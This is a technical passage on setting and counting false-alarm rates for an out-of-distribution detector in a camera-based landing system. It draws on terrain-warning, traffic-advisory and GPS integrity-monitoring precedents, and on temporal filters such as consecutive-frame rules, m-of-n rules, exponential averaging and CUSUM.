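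Its designers follow three principles: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. For small civil aircraft, LeClair and colleagues translate the second principle into nuisance rates. They class a nuisance activation as minor and set a goal of 10⁻³ per flight hour in cruise at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. They allow more at lower altitudes, up to 10⁻¹ for an aircraft that flies continuously at the minimum clearance over mountains. They class erroneous activations, such as those caused by an error in the terrain map, as major or hazardous. For erroneous activations that could cause a collision, they propose the same limits as for false traffic advisories.

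These nuisance figures are useful because they cover equipment that is working properly, but little evidence supports them. The goal of 10⁻³ per hour comes from a limit on how often traffic systems may fail to perform their function, not from research on what pilots will tolerate. The test flights behind the proposal totaled 61.3 hours. At 10⁻³ per hour, we would expect 0.06 nuisance activations in that time, so even having none could not confirm that the goal was met. The proposal is also not FAA policy.

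### An hourly limit in machine learning

AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, a machine-learning competition, asked entrants to spot other aircraft in video from a single camera, as a step towards drones that can avoid collisions. The organizers allowed 0.5 false alarms per flight hour and excluded entries above that limit from the ranking. They reasoned that a false alarm could make a drone leave its planned route and meet obstacles it had not seen.

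They counted false alarms by track, meaning a series of detections that the software attributes to one object. If the software mistook a cloud for an aircraft for five seconds, the 50 wrong frames would count as one false alarm, because the drone would probably manoeuvre only once. They scored detection by encounter. For an encounter to count as detected, the software had to follow the other aircraft for at least three seconds, in most cases before it came within 300 metres.

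A separate competition on the same data scored single frames, with a limit of 0.0005 false detections per image, or 18 an hour at 10 frames per second. Several teams entered the same software in both competitions, so the two counts can be compared. On AIcrowd's final leaderboards, one entry had about six false detections for each false alarm and another had about 63, so no fixed factor would convert one rate into the other.

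The top entry in the tracking competition detected 95.1 percent of encounters with 0.30 false alarms per hour. Seven of the twelve entries listed, including the organizers' baseline, exceeded the false alarm limit. All the published alarm rates are whole multiples of 0.0761 per hour, as they would be if the test lasted about 13 hours. The top entry's rate is therefore probably based on only four false alarms.

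This limit is a better precedent for an OOD detector than the equipment limits, because it covers mistakes by software that is working as designed. At 0.5 alarms per hour, a 77-second approach would have an average of 0.011 alarms, or about one alarm every 93 approaches. That is roughly 150 times the go-around budget.

Few papers include even this comparison. *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception* (2025) reports that AUROC improved from 0.80 to 0.88 on a similar task, but AUROC can't show whether a detector meets an hourly limit.

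| System | Limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning, as installed | 10⁻⁴ per flight hour | Undetected or latent equipment failures |
| Traffic resolution advisories | 10⁻⁴ per flight hour near airports, 10⁻⁵ en route | System failures |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance (proposed) | Goal of 10⁻³ in cruise, at most 10⁻¹ per flight hour at low level | Unneeded activations of a working system |
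| Airborne Object Tracking challenge | 0.5 per flight hour | All false tracks |

A manufacturer shouldn't adopt the 10⁻⁴ figure from the first two rows as a nuisance limit for an OOD detector, because terrain and traffic systems can meet that figure and still give many more nuisance alerts.

### What crews do after too many alarms

The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the system, so the crew may ignore a real alert. Terrain warnings have had this problem, because pilots who legitimately fly lower than the system expects get repeated warnings about ground they can see.

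Vertical's *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* describes an accident at Hageland, a US air carrier whose pilots routinely switched off the terrain alerts. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the alerts were probably off on the accident flight, so the system gave no warning before the aircraft hit the ground. According to AIN's *FAA Warns About Muting TAWS Aural Alerts* (2023), the FAA found that switched-off systems and ignored warnings, combined with worsening weather, had caused several such accidents. In 2024, a committee at the aviation standards body RTCA was still considering ways to stop operators from leaving forward-looking terrain alerts off indefinitely (RTCA, 2024).

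These cases show that pilots will silence a system that gives too many nuisance alarms, but not what alarm rate they would have accepted, because accident investigators don't study the many flights on which pilots tolerated the alarms.

The share of alarms that are justified probably matters as well as the number of alarms. Suppose the landing camera's detector raises an alarm on one familiar approach in twenty, as in the rate equation. A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would get about 15 alarms a year. One alarm in 180 would be justified, meaning that it coincides with an unsafe error, so the pilot would get a justified alarm about once in 12 years. If the detector raised alarms on only 7 × 10⁻⁵ of familiar approaches, the same pilot would get an alarm about once in three years, and 28 percent of alarms would be justified.

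Switching off the detector has the same effect on missed errors as a hidden hardware failure. At 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ unsafe errors per approach, switching it off on 3 percent of approaches would add about 9 × 10⁻⁶ missed errors per approach, almost the whole limit for a major failure condition. Hardware failures in the earlier example disabled the detector on only 0.05 percent of approaches, so a high nuisance rate could reduce safety more than unreliable hardware.

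### Sharing the budget and inhibiting alarms

A landing camera may have several monitors, such as an OOD detector, a check on the aircraft's position, a model-scope monitor and an output check. If any of them can force a go-around, they have to share the limit of 7 × 10⁻⁵ nuisance alarms per approach. An equal split gives each of the four 1.75 × 10⁻⁵. This keeps the combined rate within the limit however much their alarms overlap, because that rate can't exceed the sum of their separate rates.

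Most of the allowed nuisance alarms should go to the monitors that catch the most unsafe errors per nuisance alarm. Based on the tests by Dario and colleagues, the model-scope monitor would get a larger share than the OOD monitor. An equal split is simpler but would catch fewer unsafe errors for the same number of nuisance alarms. If one event, such as glare, triggers several monitors, the software can combine their alerts into one, as the FAA recommends for alerts that follow from each other.

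Designers can also inhibit an alarm, which prevents it from appearing. The FAA allows this in phases of flight, such as takeoff, where the crew's awareness or response would be more dangerous than no response. In its alerting circular, the FAA recommends inhibiting an alert when it could create a hazard by distracting the crew. Pilots may also inhibit some alerts, but the cockpit must then show clearly that they have done so. The manufacturer should document tests and analyses showing that inhibiting alerts doesn't reduce safety.

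Inhibiting the landing camera's alarm over the last half nautical mile of a 3-mile approach would remove only about 17 percent of nuisance alarms if they were spread evenly. Any unsafe error that began in that stretch would become a missed detection. If 10 percent of the errors on unfamiliar inputs began there, the detector's miss probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.145, and the rate of missed detections on unfamiliar inputs would rise from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. An inhibit makes sense where a sudden loss of guidance would be more dangerous than the error itself, or where the pilots can already see the runway and don't need the camera.

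Changing the threshold during the approach is a less drastic option. In EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.010 Required Functions and Interfaces*, the clearance that a terrain warning system requires shrinks as the aircraft nears the runway. Over roughly the last nautical mile, EASA advises setting this clearance to minimize nuisance alerts. The landing camera's detector could likewise use a different threshold for each part of the approach. The engineer would measure the nuisance rate in each part, and the total would have to stay within the same 7 × 10⁻⁵.

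## Counting alarms per hour when frames are correlated

The calculation converted the go-around budget of 7 × 10⁻⁵ alarms per approach to 3 × 10⁻⁸ per frame only because it treated every frame as independent. But glare that pushes one frame's score over the threshold will probably do the same to the next. An engineer counting alarms therefore has to count alarm episodes, which are unbroken runs of flagged frames. If the software alerts the crew at the first flagged frame, with no temporal filter, each episode causes one alarm.

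### Flagged frames and alarm episodes

The simplest model of this correlation is a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of flagging the next frame depends only on whether the detector flagged the current one. Suppose the detector flags 1 percent of familiar frames overall, and after flagging one frame it flags the next with probability 0.9. The 1 percent rate alone gives 108,000 × 0.01 = 1,080 flagged frames per hour, as before.

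An episode ends when an unflagged frame follows a flagged one, which happens after a tenth of flagged frames. Each episode ends exactly once, so the number of endings is the number of episodes:

1,080 × (1 − 0.9) = 108 alarm episodes per hour

The average episode lasts 1,080 ÷ 108 = 10 frames, or a third of a second. If the frames were independent, the detector would flag each one with probability 0.01 regardless of earlier frames, and there would be 1,069 episodes an hour, nearly one for every flagged frame.

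These are hours of camera operation. A 77-second approach would have about 2.3 episodes, which count as 2.3 per flight hour under the FAA's one-hour rule, or about 33,000 times the go-around budget. Longer episodes would reduce the count, but an approach has only about 2,300 frames, so if the detector flags 1 percent of all frames, at least 1 percent of approaches must contain a flag. Even if all the flags fell in that 1 percent of approaches, the rate would be about 140 times the budget.

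For any pattern of flags, whether or not it follows a Markov chain, the number of episodes is the number of flagged frames divided by the average episode length. The Markov chain adds an assumption about how episode lengths vary. With a persistence of 0.9, about 4 percent of episodes would last more than a second, and practically none would last ten seconds. But an hour with 107 single-frame flickers and one 32-second stretch of glare would also have 1,080 flagged frames, 108 episodes and a measured persistence of 0.9. A designer choosing a temporal filter would need to know which of these patterns the detector produces.

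Doubling the camera's frame rate to 60 frames per second would double the number of flagged frames, but a glint lasting a third of a second would still be one episode.

### Rice's formula

A model in continuous time avoids the dependence on frame rate. Stephen Rice, who studied electrical noise at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a formula in the 1940s for how often a randomly varying signal rises through a given level:

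ν = (σ′ ÷ 2πσ) × exp(−(u − μ)² ÷ 2σ²)

| Symbol | Meaning for the detector |
|---|---|
| ν | Expected number of upward crossings of the threshold per second |
| u | Threshold |
| μ | Mean score on familiar images |
| σ | Standard deviation of those scores |
| σ′ | Standard deviation of the score's rate of change per second |

Every episode that begins during the recording begins with an upward crossing. To cross in the next instant, the score has to be just below the threshold and rising fast enough to reach it. In a stationary Gaussian process, the score and its rate of change at the same moment are independent, so the crossing rate is the probability density of the score at u multiplied by the average upward speed, with falling scores counted as zero speed. The density is exp(−(u − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π)) and the average upward speed is σ′ ÷ √(2π). Their product is Rice's formula.

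The factor σ′ ÷ 2πσ is the rate at which the score rises through its mean. An engineer can estimate it by counting those crossings in a few minutes of video. A rate of 0.45 per second would give the same 108 episodes an hour as the Markov example when the detector flags 1 percent of frames. The table uses the same rate with higher thresholds.

| Familiar frames flagged | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Flagged frames per hour | Alarm episodes per hour | Average episode |
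|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1,080 | 108 | 10 frames |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 6.7 frames |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.11 | 0.020 | 5.4 frames |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.12 | 0.016 | 0.0033 | 5.0 frames |

The last row meets the go-around budget. Episodes become shorter as the threshold rises because the score only just reaches it before falling back. An engineer who measured a persistence of 0.9 at the 1 percent threshold and used it at the highest threshold would expect half as many alarms as the formula gives with the correct persistence.

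Treating frames as independent would require a threshold of 5.42 standard deviations, so allowing for correlation lowers it by 0.3 standard deviations. With an AUROC of 0.99 and normally distributed scores of equal spread, the detector then catches 3.4 percent of OOD frames instead of 1.7 percent. Correlation makes the false alarm budget easier to meet, but the detector still misses about 97 percent of OOD frames.

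### How detector scores depart from the formula

Rice's formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, that their statistics stay constant over time and that they vary smoothly. Known detectors give reason to doubt all three assumptions.

The detector that Dario and colleagues tested flags an image when any of four properties is extreme. The largest of the four deviations doesn't follow a normal curve, even if each property does, so an engineer could instead apply the formula to each property separately, at both ends of its range, and add the results. The total can be higher than the number of new episodes but not lower, because an episode can start only when at least one property crosses its limit. Dario and colleagues fitted beta distributions, so each property may need rescaling to a normal curve first.

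The alarm rate is more sensitive to the distribution of scores than to the correlation between frames. At a threshold of 5.12 standard deviations, the rate would rise almost tenfold if the true spread were 10 percent larger than assumed, but would only double if the scores varied twice as fast.

The landing camera's score may also drift during an approach, as one detector's did in the lunar lander experiment. The engineer can divide the approach into short segments, measure μ, σ and σ′ in each, and add up the expected crossings from all the segments.

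The score is not smooth if pixel noise makes it jitter from frame to frame. A score near the threshold could then cross it many times during one glint, and a camera with a higher frame rate would record more crossings. A first-order Gauss-Markov process, a common model of navigation errors, is an extreme case, so jagged that its crossing rate in continuous time is infinite. Engineers using that model have to simulate it at the system's sampling rate.

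A simple check is to count upward crossings at several thresholds and plot the natural logarithm of the count against ((u − μ) ÷ σ)². If Rice's formula holds, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −1/2. If there are more crossings than expected at the highest thresholds, the line may not be reliable beyond the highest recorded score.

### How satellite navigation handled correlated samples

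Designers of GPS receivers faced a similar problem decades ago. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position. With five or more, it can also check whether their signals agree, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver calculates a test statistic from the disagreement and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) lists the requirements the FAA used at the time to evaluate RAIM. RAIM had to detect at least 99.9 percent of satellite malfunctions that took the position error past a protection limit. It could raise at most 0.002 alarms per hour, true and false combined.

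The FAA's *TSO-C129a, Airborne Supplemental Navigation Equipment Using the Global Positioning System (GPS)* requires receivers to update the displayed navigation information at least once a second, or 3,600 times an hour. But the errors in successive positions are similar. Until May 2000, the largest error was Selective Availability, which the US military deliberately added to civilian signals. *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159* (Lee and Van Dyke, 2002) gives the error's correlation time as two minutes.

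If a new independent sample arrives every two minutes, an hour contains 30 of them. The limit per sample is then:

0.002 ÷ 30 = 1/15,000

For a receiver tracking five satellites, with normally distributed errors, this corresponds to a threshold of 4.0 standard deviations. For a stricter limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same division gives 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ per sample, which corresponds to a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations.

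Lee and Van Dyke confirm the second per-sample figure, which they describe as consistent with a later receiver standard for use without Selective Availability. They give the same hourly rate, 10⁻⁶, for correlation times of two minutes and 20 minutes. The two-minute figure is probably a misprint, since an hour would then contain 30 independent samples, and 30 samples at 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ add up to 10⁻⁵. With a 20-minute correlation time, an hour contains only three independent samples, and the rate is 10⁻⁶. The same threshold can thus give hourly rates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on how quickly the errors change.

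### Why the method worked for GPS

Engineers could calculate a threshold this far into the tail because they had a physical model of the noise. Lee and Van Dyke list the sources that remained after Selective Availability ended. Errors in the satellite's clock and orbit contribute 6 metres, a figure from the US government's performance standard. Delay in the ionosphere contributes 4.5 metres at middle latitudes for a satellite directly overhead, and more for a lower one because its signal takes a longer path through the ionosphere. The lower atmosphere, reflected signals and receiver noise add small amounts. The square root of the sum of the squares of these errors gives a standard deviation of 7.5 metres for a satellite overhead and 15 metres for one 5 degrees above the horizon.

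The model was still imperfect. Lee and Van Dyke note that other analysts had each used a single value for all satellites, with values ranging from 7.5 to 12.5 metres, and that nobody had validated the formulas below 5 degrees. But the receiver could calculate each satellite's position and how much error to expect from it. A landing camera has no comparable formula for how much glare on wet asphalt will raise an OOD score.

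GPS engineers also had a figure for how often satellites fail, because the government's standard allowed up to three major failures a year across the constellation. With about eight of 24 satellites in view, this is roughly 10⁻⁴ failures per hour for one receiver. Dividing an integrity limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour by this rate gives the allowed miss probability of 0.001. The landing camera's rate equation has the same structure, but no organization guarantees a limit on how often an aircraft will meet unfamiliar conditions.

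The share of alarms that are justified also differs greatly between the two RAIM limits. At 0.002 alarms per hour, false alarms could outnumber real satellite failures by about 19 to one, while at 10⁻⁵ per hour there would be about ten real failures for each false alarm.

Finally, the test statistic and the position error grow roughly in proportion as one satellite's error grows, and the receiver can calculate their ratio from the satellites' positions. It can therefore work out which satellite's failure would be hardest to detect. Even so, according to Lee and Van Dyke, the miss probability can rise from 0.001 to around 0.01 if the ratio is 10 to 20 percent above its limit. An OOD score has no such known relation to the runway finder's position error, and tests by Dario and colleagues suggest that the relation can be very weak.

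Lee and Van Dyke rejected two alternatives that also used past measurements because their performance depended on how a fault developed. One worked well on the kinds of fault its designers had anticipated but could not guarantee the required performance on others. OOD detectors tuned to particular test conditions have the same weakness.

### Counting effective samples

Dividing an hour by the correlation time is only an approximation. A score can rise above a high threshold and fall back within one correlation time, so the probability of an alarm somewhere in that interval is higher than the probability at one instant. Engineers now correct for this with the number of effective samples:

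number of effective samples = (probability of the event during the whole interval) ÷ (probability at one instant)

For the smooth score in the Rice example, an approach of 2,300 frames has about 460 effective samples at the threshold that meets the go-around budget. At the 1 percent threshold, dividing the expected number of episodes by the flagged share gives about 230 effective samples. No single correlation time produces both numbers, so the engineer has to calculate the effective sample count at the threshold the aircraft will use.

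This correction became important in advanced RAIM, which uses several satellite constellations and allows for simultaneous faults. An earlier design relied on a simpler argument. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup's *Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019) starts from a limit of 8 × 10⁻⁶ on the probability of losing guidance in any 15 seconds. It describes the same limit as adequate for 150 seconds because errors are correlated. If the ten 15-second intervals were independent, meeting the limit in each would allow a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁵ over the full 150 seconds.

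Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, replaced such arguments with an explicit count. For undetected position errors, they showed that the number of effective samples is at most the length of the operation divided by the time to alert, which is the longest that a dangerous error may last without a warning. An error counts only if it outlasts this time, so checks spaced that far apart can't miss one. The upper bound is 25 effective samples for a 150-second approach with vertical guidance and 360 to 450 for an hour of horizontal navigation.

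The bound doesn't carry over to false alarms, which count however briefly they last. Blanch and colleagues accordingly use a separate number of effective samples for alerts. It enters the threshold for each horizontal test as follows:

threshold = Q⁻¹(P ÷ (4 × F × N))

P is the permitted probability of a false alert, F is the number of fault combinations the receiver tests, and N is the number of effective samples. The 4 covers two horizontal directions and errors of either sign. Q⁻¹ converts the resulting probability into a number of standard deviations. With P at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 100 fault combinations, the threshold is 5.96 standard deviations if N is 1 and 6.86 if N is 360. A large error in N changes the threshold only modestly, provided the normal curve is accurate that far into the tail.

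Estimates of N vary. *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* found more than 1,700 effective samples in a case study of undetected position errors. Accounting for them reduced service availability because the receiver had to meet a stricter limit at each instant. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* estimated N by simulating an hour of first-order Gauss-Markov errors many times and comparing the risk over the hour with the risk at one instant.

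Ordinary RAIM was widely used on commercial aircraft for years before researchers closely examined its number of effective samples. *Impact of Temporal Correlation of Errors on GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Song, Milner and Macabiau, 2024) said that nobody had thoroughly investigated this number, and proposed changes to the standard test procedures. RAIM is therefore a precedent for converting an hourly limit into a per-sample one, but it isn't a good reason for an authority to accept an assumed correlation time for a new kind of detector.

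### Measuring correlation in flight recordings

For the landing camera, engineers can measure correlation from recordings of familiar approaches, made at the full frame rate with every score kept in order. If the scores cross a threshold often enough, engineers can count the episodes at that threshold without a model. The persistence is 1 minus the ratio of episodes to flagged frames.

At higher thresholds, engineers have to extrapolate, and the autocorrelation of the scores helps. To calculate it at a delay of one second, they subtract the mean from every score, multiply each result by the one a second later, average the products and divide by the variance. Repeating this for other delays shows how quickly the autocorrelation fades. A common definition of the correlation time is the delay at which the autocorrelation falls to 1/e, or about 0.37.

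*Time Correlation in GNSS Positioning over Short Baselines* applied autocorrelation to satellite signals recorded by surveying equipment and found that errors remained correlated for 115 seconds on average, though the time varied with the receiver's surroundings and the satellite's height above the horizon. A camera's correlation time could likewise differ between a clear sky at noon and a low sun behind broken cloud, so a single average might not be accurate for either condition.

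The autocorrelation also depends on which mean the engineer subtracts. If it is the mean across all flights at the same distance from the runway, the autocorrelation may fall quickly at first and then level off above zero. A plateau at 0.3 would mean that about 30 percent of the variance comes from differences between flights, such as weather or a dirty lens. Subtracting each flight's own mean would hide those differences.

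Autocorrelation mostly reflects ordinary scores, but alarms come from extreme ones. Sun glare might keep the score high for 20 seconds even if ordinary variations fade within one second. Engineers should also measure episode lengths at the highest thresholds for which they have enough data, and compare them with the model's predictions.

*Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* describes ways to use measured correlation to build error models that bound the resulting navigation errors, which is safer than using a best fit. An engineer could treat detector scores similarly, but the cautious choice of correlation time is different for false alarms and missed detections. For a fixed share of flagged frames, a shorter correlation time means more false alarm episodes. A longer one is usually worse for missed detections, because a detector that misses one frame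 of fog is then more likely to miss the whole encounter.

### Alarms that cluster by flight

Some causes of alarms last for a whole approach or return at the same place and time of day. A westbound approach near sunset may have glare throughout, while most other flights have none. The average number of alarms per approach is the average of the alarm rates for each group of flights, weighted by the group's share of approaches. Rearranging the same alarms among flights does not change this average.

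The probability of at least one alarm on an approach does change. If alarms occur independently within a group at an average of λ per approach, the probability of having none is e^(−λ), so for the whole fleet:

probability of any alarm = average of (1 − e^(−λ)) over all approaches

If every approach averaged 2.3 episodes, about 90 percent of approaches would have an alarm. If all the episodes came on the one approach in twenty with a low sun ahead, those approaches would average 46 each. The overall average would still be 2.3, but only 5 percent of approaches would have an alarm. In this model, for a given overall average, differences between flights can only lower the probability of at least one alarm. The effect is negligible when every group of approaches averages far less than one alarm per approach, because the probability of at least one alarm, 1 − e^(−λ), is then almost equal to the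 group's average, λ.

How to count alarms depends on what the alarm does. If it forces a go-around, further alarms on the same approach change nothing, so the engineer should count approaches with at least one alarm. If it lights a caution each time, the engineer should count every alarm, because each one adds to the crew's workload. After a go-around, the crew could return ten minutes later to the same runway and the same glare. A second alarm would then not be independent of the first, and the flight may have to divert.

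When alarms cluster by airport, an acceptable fleet average can hide a severe local problem. At the go-around budget, the example fleet would have about 53 alarms a year. If all of them occurred at one airport with 1,500 approaches a year, on separate approaches, the rate there would be 3.5 percent, or 500 times the fleet average. Pilots based at that airport would see the alarm often enough to distrust it. Engineers should record the airport, runway and sun angle with each alarm and report the rate for each group alongside the average. Because of clustering, a thousand approaches to one runway also provide less evidence than a thousand independent approaches would, which widens the confidence interval on any measured rate.

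## Choosing a temporal filter

In the Markov example, a detector that flags 1 percent of familiar frames produces about 2.3 alarm episodes per approach, far above the go-around budget of 7 × 10⁻⁵. A temporal filter can ignore short episodes by raising an alarm only if the flags continue. This also delays real alarms and may suppress some of them. Frame-level metrics don't measure this trade-off. *From Frames to Events* (2026) points out that a video surveillance model whose output switches rapidly between normal and abnormal can have a high AUROC and still produce too many alarms to be useful.

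### Several flagged frames in a row

The simplest rule raises an alarm after k flagged frames in a row. If the detector flagged each familiar frame independently with probability p, a run of at least k would start at any given frame with probability (1 − p) × pᵏ. With p = 0.01 and k = 5, this gives about 10⁻⁵ alarms per hour of camera operation.

In the Markov example, a flag follows a flag with probability 0.9 and there are 108 episodes an hour. An episode reaches five frames if it continues four times:

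108 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 71 alarms per hour

The independence assumption is therefore wrong by a factor of more than six million. The table gives the corresponding rates for a 2,300-frame approach.

| Flagged frames required in a row | Minimum delay | Alarms per approach, independent frames | Alarms per approach, persistence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 23 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.13 s | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.17 s | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 |
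| 30 | 1.0 s | practically 0 | 0.11 |
| 75 | 2.5 s | practically 0 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 3.3 s | practically 0 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Meeting the budget takes 100 frames, whereas an engineer who assumed independence would choose four. The 100 frames cause a delay of 3.3 seconds, during which an aircraft at 140 knots travels about 240 metres and descends about 13 metres on a standard 3-degree path.

The required length depends heavily on the persistence. If the persistence were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the rule would need 191 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The calculation also assumes that episode lengths follow the Markov pattern. In the earlier example of 107 flickers and one 32-second stretch of glare, requiring two frames in a row would remove every flicker, but only a filter longer than 32 seconds would remove the glare alarm. One glare alarm per hour of operation is about 0.02 per approach, or 300 times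 the budget.

Requiring several alarms in a row can reduce false alarms less than expected. *MEDIC* (2025), on monitoring data quality in particle colliders, reports a false positive rate of about 18 percent per window of data and expects the rate to fall exponentially if several consecutive windows must be anomalous. The rate also falls exponentially in the Markov example, but each extra frame multiplies it by 0.9 rather than 0.01. Sliding windows overlap, so neighbouring windows are also likely to be wrong together.

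### How long the alarm can wait

The allowed time to alarm is the longest delay, measured from the start of an unsafe error, that still lets the crew prevent the outcome. It corresponds to the time to alert in satellite navigation. An engineer can derive it from the hazard:

allowed time to alarm = time until the error uses up the safety margin − crew response time − recovery time

Suppose a wrong position makes the aircraft descend 3 metres per second too fast, and it has 30 metres of height to spare. It would use up that margin in 10 seconds. If the crew needs 4 seconds to respond and the aircraft needs 3 seconds to recover, the alarm has to come within 3 seconds. These values are assumed. A real assessment would take them from simulator trials and aircraft performance data.

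If the unfamiliar condition and the error began together, the 100-frame filter would always miss this deadline, however good the detector was, and the miss probability M in the rate equation would be 1. If the aircraft instead entered fog 5 seconds before the runway finder went wrong, the filter would have 8 seconds. Test recordings should therefore mark the start of both the condition and the error.

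The margin usually shrinks as the aircraft descends, so the allowed time also shrinks. Even without a crew response time, a 3.3-second filter can't raise an alarm for an encounter that begins in the last 3.3 seconds of the approach. If encounters were equally likely to begin at any moment, 4.3 percent would begin that late. These misses alone would account for most of the 5 percent miss probability assumed in the rate equation's worked example.

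### Allowing gaps in the flags

A rule that requires an unbroken run is also fragile because one missed frame breaks the run. If the detector flags each OOD frame independently 95 percent of the time, the probability that it flags all of a given 100 frames is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Even if the condition lasts for the whole approach, the chance that 100 consecutive frames are flagged at any point is only about one half.

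Correlation between frames can make the detector more likely to flag every frame in a window. If it flags 95 percent of frames overall and the unflagged frames come in gaps averaging ten frames, the probability that it flags all of a given 100 frames rises to 0.56.

An m-of-n rule tolerates gaps by raising an alarm when the detector has flagged at least m of the last n frames. With independent frames, the probability that a given window meets the rule comes from the binomial distribution:

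P(at least m flags) = sum, from j = m to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames from n. The formula fails for familiar video, because one long episode can supply all m flags. In the Markov example, a rule of 102 flags in the last 120 frames gives about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ false alarms per approach, just within the budget. If the detector flags each OOD frame independently with 95 percent probability, a window of 120 OOD frames contains at least 102 flags with probability above 99.99 percent. The alarm typically comes after about 107 frames, or 3.6 seconds.

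The m-of-n rule therefore tolerates scattered misses much better than a rule requiring an unbroken run, but it takes an extra 0.3 seconds. It can't make the alarm much faster, because m must still exceed the length of nearly all false episodes.

*TrackShield* (2026), a defence for software that tracks objects in video, uses this kind of rule. One abnormal frame triggers a mild response, and a set number within a window triggers a stronger one. A camera-based landing system could similarly light a caution before disconnecting the guidance. At the caution limit of 10⁻³ per approach given earlier, a rule based on consecutive abnormal frames would need 75 of them, so the caution would come only 0.8 seconds before the disconnection.

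### Averaging the scores

A flag shows that a score passed the threshold but not by how much. Exponential averaging keeps that information by updating a running average after each frame:

new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × new score

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a smaller weight gives a longer memory. The software raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold. The rule has no built-in false alarm guarantee, so the engineer has to derive one from the distribution of the average.

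If familiar scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the average has a standard deviation of σ × √(w ÷ (2 − w)). With w at 0.05, this is 0.16σ. Now suppose that the correlation between scores falls by a factor of 0.9 with each frame of separation. The variance of the average is then larger by this factor:

(1 + 0.9 × (1 − w)) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (1 − w)) ≈ 12.8

The standard deviation of the average becomes 0.57σ, so a threshold 0.8σ above the mean is only 1.4 standard deviations up. If the scores were normally distributed, the average would exceed this threshold 8 percent of the time. If they were also independent, the threshold would be five standard deviations up, and the average would exceed it three times in ten million.

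Averaging can still be useful with the threshold at five times the correct standard deviation, or 2.9σ. If an OOD condition suddenly raised the mean score by 3.29σ, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99, the average would typically pass the threshold after about 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds. Without averaging, a similarly strict threshold would flag only a few percent of OOD frames. The gain depends on scores varying within each encounter, because averaging does not help detect encounters whose scores are low throughout.

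*Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found that exponential averages remain fairly good at detecting a shift in the mean when the data are correlated. But good detection doesn't ensure a correct false alarm rate. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many studies in which exponential averages and other methods designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on correlated data.

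### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, introduced by E. S. Page in 1954, adds up evidence of a change and resets when the evidence points the other way. In the version used by Mittag and colleagues, the running total is:

new total = max(0, old total + score − normal mean − allowance)

The allowance makes the total drift downwards while scores are normal, and the software raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. Mittag and colleagues consider the test best suited to sustained changes and less suited to isolated anomalies.

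Its usual false alarm measure is the average run length (ARL), the mean number of frames before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The landing camera's go-around budget corresponds to an ARL of 2,300 ÷ (7 × 10⁻⁵), or about 33 million frames, which is about 300 hours of camera operation.

When the distributions before and after the change are known, each frame can add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the total. This ratio compares how probable the observation is under the two distributions. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) explain in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* that if the ratio threshold is c and observations are independent and identically distributed, false alarms are on average at least c observations apart. A limit of ln(33 million), or 17.3, on the total therefore gives an ARL of at least 33 million.

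Suppose the detector flags 1 percent of familiar frames and 95 percent of OOD frames. Each flag adds ln(0.95 ÷ 0.01), or 4.55, and each unflagged frame subtracts 2.99. Four flags in a row exceed the limit. With a persistence of 0.9, the average familiar approach contains 1.7 runs that long, so the false alarm rate would be about 24,000 times the budget.

An engineer can correct the test by modelling the correlation. In the model that Polunchenko and Raghavan study, each score is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a constant and new random noise. Subtracting the predictable part leaves independent residuals, and the usual CUSUM theory applies to them as long as only the mean changes.

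The correction makes detection slower. For a long ARL, the delay is roughly ln(ARL) divided by the information each frame provides about the change. With independent normal scores, a mean shift of 3.29 standard deviations provides 3.29² ÷ 2, or 5.4 units per frame, so the delay is about three frames. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring scores, the information per frame is 19 times smaller, so the delay is about 61 frames, or 2 seconds. A condition that shifted the mean half as far would take four times as long to detect. A very sudden change would be quicker to detect, because the jump stands out from the correlated noise.

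Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, built a CUSUM-type test that allows for correlation and used it to monitor the errors of software that predicts where nearby cars will go. They found that these errors switch between a low and a high mode even in familiar traffic, so the test compares pairs of successive errors with their normal pattern. On highway data, it had an AUROC of 0.93 and an FPR95 of 24 percent, compared with 0.74 and 57 percent for the better of two single-frame methods and 0.88 and 36 percent for the best of three other CUSUM methods. The software can measure its true error once the other cars have moved, an advantage that a landing camera lacks.

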